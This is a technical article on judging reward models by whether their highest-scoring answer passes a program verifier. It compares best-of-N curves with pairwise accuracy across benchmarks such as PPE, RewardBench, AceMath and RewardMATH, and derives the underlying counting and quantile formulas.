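# Judging reward models by whether their top pick passes a verifier

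## Reward models, verifiers and the two ways of testing a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots, on qualities that nobody can express as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. The language model that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards.

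Reward models spread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, had them rank answers to the same prompts, and trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Then they trained the policy to produce answers with high scores. They note that these scores reflect the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

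The training data usually take the form of pairs: one prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to preferences:

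P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because the formula uses only the gap, a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and the training gives no reason to compare scores across prompts. Any sensible test therefore compares answers to the same prompt. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this way of training reward models as standard, with labels from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both.

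A trained reward model has two main uses. The first is best-of-N selection, in which the developer samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The second is training the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly samples answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, which a reward model can supply by scoring a batch of samples.

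### Why a reward model is hard to grade

The obvious way to test a reward model is to hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. There is no independent measure of helpfulness, so the test labels come from the same kind of human judgement as the training labels and have the same faults.

Those faults are substantial. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, researchers collected four human judgements on each pair of answers from annotators who had passed a qualification test. Their agreement ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the kind of task. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree. If a reward model scores 68% on such a set, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 32% is the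 model's error and how much is label noise.

A bias shared by the annotators and the reward model is worse than noise, because testing on held-out pairs doesn't reveal it. If annotators prefer longer answers, a reward model that has learned the same preference scores higher on those pairs because of this flaw.

One can also test a reward model without a proxy, by training a policy against it and evaluating that policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Wen, Lou and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, add that a bad result does not show whether the reward model or the rest of the training was at fault. If the trained policy is a general chatbot, somebody still has to judge its answers, which again requires human votes.

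Tasks with checkable answers partly avoid this problem. A program can check whether a maths answer equals the known solution, regardless of the answer's length, politeness or formatting. Frick and colleagues chose such tasks for part of their benchmark because the correctness labels need neither a language model as judge nor an expert's opinion. They openly assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This assumption seems safe enough for an exam question, but it helps little with a condolence letter, for which no program can supply a label.

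When a program can check the answers to a task, training on that task often doesn't require a reward model. Developers now routinely train policies directly on the program's output, which Lambert treats as a separate stage of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Checkable tasks are still useful for testing reward models because the models' choices can be compared with the correct answers. People who rely on these tests assume that a reward model that can find the right answers there will also be useful where no check exists, but the tests alone cannot show whether it will.

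### What counts as a verifier

A verifier is an automatic check that marks an answer pass or fail. For a maths problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference solution. For a programming task, it runs the code against unit tests, which are short programs that check whether known inputs produce the expected outputs. For the instruction "Answer without the letter u", an example from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), it searches the answer for that letter. None of these checks depends on anyone's taste, but each can go wrong. For instance, a maths answer can pass because its final number is right even though the argument is wrong.

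Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used "verifier" differently, for a learned model that reads a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. Later authors call that an outcome reward model, as Lambert explains. It is a reward model in the sense used here, since it learns its scores from examples and can be wrong in ways that no one programmed. The verifier in the sense used here was the comparison of final answers that produced the training labels and graded the results in their experiments.

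### One prompt, four answers, two tests

A made-up example shows how the two tests work. The prompt is "A train ticket costs £14 and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay?" The right answer is £49. The policy produces four answers, and a reward model scores them.

| Answer | Verifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Adults £28, children £21, so £49." | pass | 1.9 |
| B: "Five tickets cost £70, and half of that is £35." | fail | 0.4 |
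| C: A neat step-by-step solution that adds £28 and £21 to get £47 | fail | 2.3 |
| D: "£70." | fail | −1.1 |

The pair test takes one right and one wrong answer and records whether the right one scores higher. These four answers allow three such pairs. A scores above B and D but below C, so the reward model ranks two of the three pairs correctly. A static pair benchmark, meaning a fixed set of better and worse answers, typically stores only one pair per prompt. Whether the reward model succeeds on this prompt therefore depends on which wrong answer the benchmark's makers paired with A.

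The top-pick test uses all four answers. C has the highest score, but the verifier compares £47 with £49 and finds that they don't match, so the prompt counts as a failure. Overrating one wrong answer is enough to fail this test, even though it makes the reward model misrank only a third of the pairs here.

The two tests also have different chance levels. A reward model that scored responses at random would rank half of all pairs correctly on any prompt. In the top-pick test, it would succeed as often as the policy does by itself, which is one time in four on this prompt and could be nine times in ten on an easier one. A top-pick result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the policy's own success rate.

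The pair test can use verifier labels instead of human preferences. Frick and colleagues compute both pair and top-pick results from the same stored answers and verifier labels. For the pair test, they draw pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from each set. Choosing between pairs and top picks is separate from choosing between human labels and a verifier, though discussions of reward models often conflate the two.

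### From grade-school maths to RewardBench

The top-pick procedure began as a way to solve more problems. Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and fine-tuned a policy on its training portion. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a reward model on the labels. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a reward model. Accuracy began to fall when they sampled more than 400 solutions per problem.

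They also used the solve rate to compare reward models. A version trained to give a score after every token (a word or piece of a word) ended up with a higher solve rate than a version trained to score only the complete solution. However, a large policy with a small reward model did much better than a small policy with a large reward model. The solve rate reflects the policy at least as much as the reward model, so a fair comparison of reward models has to use the same policy.

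In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) judged reward models by the share of problems on which the top-scoring solution had the right final answer. They generated solutions with one fixed policy at each model scale and did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether outcome or process supervision produces a better reward model. An outcome-supervised model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, while a process-supervised model is trained on labels for each step of the solution. The process-supervised model's score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct.

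Lightman and colleagues tested both reward models on 500 problems from MATH, a collection much harder than GSM8K, with 1,860 sampled solutions to each. Taking the process-supervised model's top pick solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised model's top pick and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. The process-supervised model's lead widened as the number of samples grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-supervised model got slightly worse with more samples, while the process-supervised model held steady.

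The majority-voting baseline deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a table of reward models alone would not show how little the outcome-supervised model added. That model was fine-tuned from GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, yet it beat majority voting by less than three points. On a separate set of recent exam questions, with 100 samples each, it did worse than majority voting in all three Advanced Placement subjects (68.9% against 80.0% in calculus, for example). It scored higher overall only because of its lead on the AMC mathematics competitions.

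Lightman and colleagues point out that the headline comparison is also confounded by differences in training data. The process-supervised model learned from about 800,000 human labels on steps, in solutions chosen to be convincing but wrong, while the outcome-supervised model learned from a different and much larger set of ordinary samples. The 5.8-point gap therefore compares two finished reward models and doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. They got much better evidence for their claim by training smaller reward models on identical solutions, with the large process-supervised model providing the labels instead of humans. Step-level feedback did better at every training set size, this time with picks from 500 samples.

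Outside mathematics, a different test became common. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 with 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four sections covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random scoring gets 50%. A fifth section of older preference datasets counts at half weight in the overall score. The team tried to avoid matters of taste by building pairs in which the rejected answer is worse for a definite reason, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. They evaluated more than 80 models, and the best open one scored 89.0 overall, with 97.3 on reasoning and 76.8 on harder chat.

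Pair benchmarks caught on because they need no sampling from a policy, require only two scores per prompt, and cover subjects that have no verifier. In 2025, Malik and colleagues called RewardBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

In the maths portion, however, the right answer is a human-written reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model. A reward model could get many of those pairs right by telling human writing from machine writing, without following the algebra, and the 97.3 doesn't rule this out. Frick and colleagues object more generally that artificially produced errors don't look like the ones a reward model has to score in use. For the part of their own benchmark that tests correctness, they went back to sampling, taking 32 answers to each prompt from the same language model and labelling every one with a verifier. RewardBench 2 moved partly in the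 same direction. Most of its prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%, but the answers come from a mixed pool of 20 models and human writers.

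## How the test is run: sampled answers, curves and summary scores

Frick and colleagues sampled the 32 answers per prompt for a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE is a good case to follow in detail because they published all of it and later researchers have run their own reward models on the same answers. One part of PPE consists of 16,038 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The other part, which matters here, uses verifiers.

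The test uses prompts whose answers can be checked by a program, called the verifier. For each prompt, the tester samples K answers from a policy, runs the verifier on every answer, and stores the answers with their pass or fail results as a candidate pool. The reward model then scores the answers in each pool, and the tester calculates how often the highest-scoring answer passes. Only the scores change between reward models, so anyone with a new one can reuse an old pool and skip the sampling and checking.

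### Building the pools

Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions whose constraints a program can check). For each benchmark, four policies each answered up to 500 randomly chosen prompts, 32 times per prompt. The policies were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each pool of 32 answers comes from one policy, so a reward model can't pick the right answer based on which language model wrote it.

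On MBPP-Plus, some policies wrote almost the same program 32 times, which left the reward model nothing to choose between. The team therefore asked the policies to add comments explaining each part of the code, which made the answers longer and more varied. Some of the instructions were also ambiguous, so the team put the standard tests into the prompt as examples and graded the programs on the larger set of remaining tests. For MATH, they replaced text matching with a symbolic solver, so that 1¾ and 7/4 both count as right.

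Next they discarded every prompt on which the policy got all 32 answers right or all 32 wrong, because no choice of answer could change the result. They also discarded prompts with under 10% or over 90% right answers, with exceptions for benchmarks that had very few valid options. With 32 answers, a prompt needs between 4 and 28 right ones to pass this second filter. From the remaining prompts they drew 128 per policy and benchmark, or fewer where a benchmark had too few. This gave 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

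This filter makes reward models easier to compare by removing prompts that can't separate them, but the filtered score doesn't estimate how much a reward model would help on MATH or GPQA as a whole. Suppose a policy always solves 40% of a benchmark's prompts, never solves another 30%, and gets half its answers right on the rest. A random pick is then right 55% of the time across the benchmark. If a reward model raises success on the mixed prompts from 50% to 65%, the filtered score rises by 15 points, but success on the whole benchmark rises by only 4.5 points, to 59.5%.

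The cutoffs at 10% and 90% are harder to defend than removing prompts that no reward model could affect. A reward model can help most when the policy finds the right answer only once or twice in 32 tries, and can do most harm when 30 answers are right and it picks one of the two wrong ones. PPE contains almost no prompts of either kind. Frick and colleagues wanted to avoid prompts that were too easy and answers that were right only because the policy had guessed the letter. But a guess among GPQA's four choices is right 25% of the time, so prompts on which the policy guesses still pass the filter.

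### From a pool to a curve

The best-of-N curve shows how often the reward model's top pick passes the verifier as N grows. V_N is its value at N. At N = 1 the reward model has only one answer to choose from, so V_1 is the base rate p, the share of the policy's answers that pass.

One could estimate V_N by drawing N answers from the pool at random, checking the one with the highest score, and repeating this thousands of times. Counting gives the exact result with less work. Sort the K answers from the lowest score to the highest, and let y_j be 1 if the answer at rank j passes and 0 if it fails. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. There are C(K, N) ways to draw N answers from the pool. The answer at rank j is the top pick exactly when the other N − 1 answers all come from the j − 1 answers below it, and there are C(j−1, N−1)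 ways for that to happen. Therefore:

V_N = Σ_j [C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N)] × y_j

Suppose a pool has five answers whose labels, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. There are ten ways to draw three of them. The answer at rank 3 scores highest in one of these draws, the answer at rank 4 in three, and the answer at rank 5 in six. Only the answers at ranks 3 and 4 pass, so V_3 = (1 + 3)/10 = 4/10.

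The oracle ceiling for the same pool is the chance that at least one of the N answers passes. No selection method can beat it. Three of the five answers fail, so the ceiling here is 1 − C(3, N)/C(5, N).

| N | V_N | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The reward model orders four of these pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%, even though V_5 is 0.

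*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of count and explains why it is unbiased. If the policy produced the answers independently, every subset of N answers is itself a fair sample. Averaging over all the subsets makes full use of the answers already generated.

The estimate still gets rougher as N approaches K. The top-ranked answer has a weight of N/K in the sum, so in a PPE pool, where K = 32, it has half the total weight at N = 16. At N = 32 it has all the weight, and each prompt contributes a plain pass or fail. The formula doesn't apply when N exceeds K. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) compute these exact curves for PPE's pools and prove that no finite pool can guarantee that a curve keeps rising past the pool's size. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve.

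A language model that grades answers from 1 to 10 will give many the same grade. Gui and colleagues average the labels within each group of tied answers, which is equivalent, on average, to breaking the tie at random. If the top two answers in the example had equal scores, V_5 would be 0.5. A program that kept tied answers in file order would report 0 or 1, depending on which came last.

### Reducing the curve to one number

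A curve with 32 points is awkward to put on a leaderboard, so Frick and colleagues reduce it to several summary scores. The maximum is the curve's highest point, which is 0.5 in the example. The end score is the value at the largest N, which is 0 in the same example.

The maximum can make a reward model look better than it is. The curve includes V_1, the base rate, so the maximum cannot fall below it, even for a reward model that does worse with every extra answer. PPE includes a crude rule that always picks the longest answer. On GPT-4o mini's answers, the rule's maximum is 0.554 and its end score is 0.425. Someone who saw only the maximum might think the rule worked moderately well. The maximum also assumes that the developer knows the best N, and finding it normally requires labelled answers.

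The third score is an error, calculated as the squared difference between the label of the reward model's pick and the best label in the draw, averaged over draws and all values of N. With pass-or-fail labels, the difference is always 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the error is the average gap between the oracle ceiling and the curve. In the example, the gaps are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the error is 0.5. Unlike the maximum, this score gets worse when the curve falls.

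PPE also reports two scores that don't use the curve. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure for yes-or-no classifiers. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. On a single prompt, this is the pairwise accuracy over every possible pair of right and wrong answers. Frick and colleagues first rescale the scores on each prompt to run from 0 to 1. This affects the AUC only when it compares answers to different prompts, since rescaling doesn't change the order within a prompt. The second score is pairwise accuracy on five sampled pairs per prompt. They added it for language models prompted to act as judges, which can't easily compare 32 answers at once.

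None of these numbers separates the reward model's contribution from the policy's. A simple fix is to measure the gain over the base rate as a share of the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (V_N − p) / (ceiling at N − p)

A random pick scores 0 and a perfect selector scores 1. The reward model in the example scores 0.33 at N = 2, 0 at N = 3 and −0.67 at N = 5. For a whole benchmark, it is safer to average the curve and the ceiling over prompts before dividing, because a tiny change can produce an enormous ratio on a prompt with hardly any room for improvement. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides a basis for such a scale. It defines the value of any selection rule as the expected true quality of what the rule picks, and treats the random pick and the perfect selector as two such rules alongside the judge.

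### Estimating the curve from few labels, and choosing N

The counting formula requires a label for every answer in the pool. A verifier can supply these labels easily, but a developer may have only a log of past use, with one answer per prompt and one outcome for that answer. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a third-party in-car assistant with the user feedback it has collected. The usual estimators for such logs require each answer's probability under the policy, and many commercial interfaces return only the text.

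Their estimator, BoN-DR, uses ranks instead of those probabilities. For each logged prompt, one samples M more answers from the same policy and scores all M + 1 answers, but doesn't label the new ones. One also needs some predictor of how good an answer is, which can be crude. The estimate for a prompt then has two parts:

estimate = (average predicted quality of the best-of-N pick) + w × (observed outcome − predicted outcome of the logged answer)

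The first part uses the counting formula from above, with predictions in place of labels. The second part corrects it using the one observed outcome. The weight w is the probability that best-of-N returns the logged answer, divided by the probability that a single random draw does. If L of the M extra answers score lower than the logged one, and there are no ties or duplicates, then w = N × C(L, N−1) / C(M, N−1).

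With N = 2 and M = 4, a logged answer that scores higher than three of the four extra answers gets a weight of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If the predictor gave it a 60% chance of passing and it passed, the correction is 1.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6. A logged answer that scores lowest gets a weight of zero, since best-of-2 would never return it. Corrections can be this large on a single prompt, but they average out over many prompts.

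"DR" stands for doubly robust. The weighted corrections cancel a bad predictor's bias on average, and when the predictor is good they are small, so the estimate is precise. Schweisthal and colleagues checked this in simulations with a deliberately faulty predictor. The 95% confidence intervals based on the predictor alone never contained the true value, while BoN-DR's intervals contained it about 94% of the time at both N = 8 and N = 256. BoN-DR's average interval was almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8, because few logged answers rank high enough to be useful for estimating the effect of such extreme selection.

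They also tested BoN-DR on GSM8K, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems from three policies, with two reward models picking the answers. Every answer had an exact-match label, so they could compare the estimates with the true curve, but the estimator used only one label per prompt. BoN-DR tracked the true curve more closely than the alternatives. At N = 256, reweighting the observed labels without a predictor gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as BoN-DR's.

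The estimates can also guide the choice of N. Because the highest estimate may be due to luck, Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule than taking the N with the highest estimated value. For each candidate N, they estimate the improvement over N = 1 and subtract a margin for uncertainty to get a lower bound. They then take the N with the largest lower bound, or stay at N = 1 if no lower bound is above zero. Suppose the estimated gain is 3 points with a margin of 2 at N = 4, and 5 points with a margin of 6 at N = 64. The lower bounds are 1 and −1, so the cautious rule picks N = 4 even though N = 64 has the higher estimate.

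The margins must hold for all the candidates at once, because the search tends to pick ones that scored well by luck. Schweisthal and colleagues get such margins by repeatedly reweighting the prompts at random and recording the largest error across the candidates. With enough logged prompts, there is then a probability of, say, 95% that the chosen N is no worse than a single sample. In their tests with the policy Qwen3.5-4B and a small, weak reward model, always using N = 256 was often worse than not selecting at all. The cautious rule made harmful choices less often than the obvious rule.

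A benchmark like PPE doesn't need the estimator, since every answer already has a label. The rule for choosing N would still be useful there, because reporting the maximum of a curve means choosing the N with the highest estimate on the same data used to grade the result.

### Three baselines

The cheapest baseline is a random pick, whose expected score at every N is the base rate.

Majority voting is a harder baseline to beat than a random pick. It works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not directly for programs, since two correct programs rarely match word for word. Lightman and colleagues' outcome-supervised model only narrowly beat majority voting on MATH. A reward model that can't beat it adds nothing on tasks where voting works, however well it does against a random pick.

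The longest-answer rule tests for a bias towards length, and its score on PPE depends on which labels are used. The rule agrees with PPE's human votes 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, which agrees 59.3% of the time. On the pairs with verifier labels, the rule averages 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

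Frick and colleagues include the longest-answer rule in their per-benchmark tables, but not a random pick or a majority vote. Without the random pick's score, which is the base rate, a reader can't compute the normalised gain.

### What PPE found

The table shows the range of scores for the nine general-purpose reward models that Frick and colleagues also used to train policies. The best-of-N scores they report for each benchmark are evidently maxima, because otherwise the longest-answer rule could hardly score 0.57 on MBPP-Plus while getting 69% of that benchmark's pairs wrong.

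| Benchmark | Pairwise accuracy, nine reward models | Pairwise accuracy, longest answer | Maximum of curve, nine reward models | Maximum of curve, longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.54–0.77 | 0.48 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.49 |
| MATH | 0.63–0.79 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.35 |
| GPQA | 0.53–0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.42 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.44–0.74 | 0.31 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.57 |
| IFEval | 0.54–0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.54 |

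The two kinds of score are not comparable across rows. MATH has the highest pairwise accuracies but rather low curves, most likely because the policies got fewer of their MATH answers right. On GPQA, all nine reward models were close to guessing. A reward model would need to know a lot of science to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one on these questions.

The code results are strange. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a small model trained on data meant to remove common biases, had the best pairwise accuracy on MBPP-Plus at 0.74. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward got 0.49. InternLM2-7B-Reward got 0.44, worse than chance, although it was the best of the nine on IFEval and second best on MATH. The longest-answer rule got 0.31, so wrong programs in these pools were usually longer than right ones, which lowered the accuracy of any reward model that favored length. The request for explanatory comments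 may have contributed, since it gave the policies more room to write at length about code that didn't work. Several of the code curves also fall as N grows.

MBPP-Plus has a large effect on the overall ranking. By mean pairwise accuracy over all five benchmarks, OffsetBias ranks second of the nine reward models and InternLM2-7B ranks eighth. Without MBPP-Plus, InternLM2-7B ranks second and OffsetBias eighth. A developer who wants a reward model for maths would do better to use the MATH column than the mean.

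The ranking of reward models can also change from one policy's answers to another's. On Llama-3-8B's answers, Nemotron had an average AUC of 0.658 and OffsetBias 0.583. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, Nemotron had 0.561 and OffsetBias 0.650. Each policy's prompts were filtered by its own success rate, so the two pools contain different questions as well as answers from different policies, and either difference could explain the reversal.

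Prompted language models did well where reasoning helps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read two answers and gave a verdict, scored 0.86 on MATH and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, ahead of all nine reward models. On MBPP-Plus it scored only 0.54.

Newer reward models have improved less on these pools than one might expect. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports mean scores on PPE's correctness part for some twenty models. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from 2025, scored 75.1%, compared with 69% for Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in the original tests. Most of the others scored between 60% and 64%, about the same as reward models in 2024. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score, got 59.8%.

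That comparison also includes RewardBench 2's four-way test, whose results sometimes differ from those on PPE's correctness pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 leads on both. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is only 1.5 points behind it on RewardBench 2, at 76.7%, but gets 54.8% on PPE's correctness pairs, not far above chance. The two scores needn't match, because RewardBench 2 covers subjects such as safety that PPE's correctness part leaves out. Still, this model's RewardBench 2 score is a poor guide to how well it picks out correct answers.

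Wang and colleagues' own reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Averaged over PPE's five benchmarks, its best-of-N curve goes as follows:

| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks that pass | 51.2% | 54.3% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 57.6% |

Each doubling of N improves the result by less than the one before, and the last 16 answers add only a quarter of a point. The distribution lets Wang and colleagues penalise answers with uncertain scores, but doing so raised the result at N = 32 by 0.16 points. The distribution was more useful for deciding when not to answer. When they dropped the 30% of prompts on which the choice between the top two answers was least certain, accuracy on the rest rose by 2.8 points on average, and by 6.2 points on MATH. Although its curve rises, this reward model is not strong by PPE's standards, as Athene-RM-70B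 has a higher maximum on all five benchmarks.

### Pools that mix answers from several models

PPE's pools resemble actual use, where a reward model chooses among answers from a single policy. Other benchmarks pool answers from several models. *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes one for mathematics, with seven sets of problems and 64 answers to each problem, eight from each of eight language models. For each of 100 random seeds, it draws 8 of the 64 answers and has the reward model pick one, then averages the results. The counting formula with K = 64 and N = 8 would give the exact value that those 100 runs approximate.

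Unlike PPE, the AceMath paper reports both majority voting and the oracle ceiling, which makes its results much easier to interpret. Averaged over the seven sets, majority voting solved 65.0% of the problems, and the ceiling was 77.2%. Answers picked by four general reward models that had ranked high on RewardBench were correct on only 61.3% to 62.8% of the problems, so majority voting would have been the better choice. Two specialised maths reward models did better than majority voting, with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B reaching 68.5% and the paper's own AceMath-72B-RM reaching 69.5%. Even AceMath-72B-RM closed only 37% of the gap between majority voting and the ceiling.

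Liu and colleagues kept the easy problems, so some sets leave little room for a reward model to improve on the vote. On GSM8K the vote gets 96.2% and the ceiling is 98.9%, a gap of 2.7 points. On OlympiadBench the gap is 16 points.

The pool mixes answers from eight models so that the results don't depend on one model's style. But the models differ greatly in ability, from 7-billion-parameter models to Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, so a reward model can score well by recognising a strong model's way of writing without checking any algebra. AceMath-72B-RM's one-point lead over its Qwen rival is weak evidence, both because of this shortcut and because its training data included answers from four of the eight models. Qwen models wrote the other half of the pool, which may have helped the Qwen reward model. In a separate test with answers from one policy, AceMath-7B-Instruct, the AceMath reward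 model's lead grew with N, and its accuracy rose from 72.6% with 8 answers to 74.4% with 128. But its training data included answers from that family of policies too.

RewardMATH, a benchmark from 2024, moves further away from sampling. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), each of the 500 MATH problems comes with one correct and nine incorrect solutions, drawn from 14 language models. A reward model succeeds if it gives the correct solution the highest score, so guessing gets 10%. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions. RewardMATH's creators wanted to avoid a flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs, where human writing gives away the correct solution.

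Many reward models that had looked nearly perfect on those pairs did badly on the new test:

| Model | RewardBench maths pairs (chance 50%) | RewardMATH (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

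Having nine rival answers instead of one explains only part of the drop, because the order of the models changes too. ArmoRM had the highest score of eleven models on the RewardBench pairs but came ninth on RewardMATH, while Skywork-o1-Open-PRM went from ninth to fourth.

Like best-of-N, RewardMATH uses the reward model's top pick, but it fixes the share of correct solutions at 10%, and its ten solutions do not come from a single policy. A best-of-N curve computed from them would therefore not describe any real use. GPT-4 also rewrote every correct solution, so a reward model that scores GPT-4's style highly has an advantage, and one that gives it low scores can fail even if it assesses the mathematics correctly.

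## Theory: what the top pick reveals that pairwise accuracy does not

RewardBench's maths pairs and RewardMATH differ in their answers as well as their tests, so either could explain why a reward model does well on the first and badly on the second. To isolate the effect of the test, we can compute both results on the same answers from one policy to one prompt. Let p be the base rate on that prompt and A the pairwise accuracy over all possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer from that policy.

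### Two samples: the tests agree

With N = 2, the policy produces two answers and the reward model picks one. Both answers are right with probability p², and then any pick passes. Both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and then any pick fails. With probability 2p(1−p) there is one of each, and the pick passes with probability A. Therefore:

V_2 = p² + 2p(1−p)A

Subtracting the base rate gives the gain from the second sample:

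V_2 − p = p(1−p)(2A − 1)

At N = 2 the oracle ceiling is p(1−p) above the base rate, so the normalised gain is 2A − 1. The five-answer pool used earlier had A = 2/3, so its normalised gain at N = 2 was 0.33. Anyone who knows p and A can calculate V_2 without running the top-pick test. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) point out in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that a second sample helps exactly when A is above one half.

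The agreement is weaker for a whole benchmark, because the top-pick test weights each prompt by p(1−p) and a typical pair test weights all prompts equally. Suppose half the prompts have a base rate p of 0.5 and half have a base rate of 0.05. One reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 0.9 on the first half and 0.5 on the second, and another has the reverse. Both average 0.7. At N = 2, the first model gains 10 points over a random pick and the second model gains 1.9, because two samples from a policy that is right 5% of the time rarely include a right answer.

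The weights change with N. At N = 32, the oracle ceiling is 0.5 above the base rate on the easier prompts and 0.76 above it on the harder ones, so skill on hard prompts now counts for more. A single average of pairwise accuracy can't match the weights at both values of N.

The formula also requires A to be measured on the policy's own answers. Pairwise accuracy on a benchmark that pairs a human-written solution with a language model's mistake is a different quantity, and V_2 can be high or low regardless of its value.

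### From two samples to many

For larger N, A is no longer enough to determine how often the top pick passes the verifier, even on one prompt with on-policy answers. That rate depends on where the right answers are in the ranking.

Each answer has a quantile u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. The correctness-by-rank curve Q(u) is the chance that an answer at quantile u is right. If no scores tie, the quantile of a random answer from the policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

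The highest of N independent quantiles is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N. The derivative of u^N is N·u^(N−1), so this is the density of the top pick's quantile. Averaging Q with that density gives:

V_N = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

At N = 1 the density is flat and V_1 is the average height of Q, which is p. At N = 2 the density is 2u, so higher-ranked answers count for more, but the middle of the ranking still matters a lot. As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the right-hand edge. The point with half the weight above it is 2^(−1/N):

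| N | Half the weight lies above this percentile |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7 |
| 32 | 97.9 |
| 64 | 98.9 |
| 1,024 | 99.93 |

Pairwise accuracy depends on Q only through its plain average and its average weighted by 2u, which determine p and V_2. Very different Q curves can share both averages and therefore have the same pairwise accuracy.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues had already described best-of-N in terms of quantiles in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), and Gui and colleagues credit them for it. The counting formula for stored pools is the finite version of the same integral.

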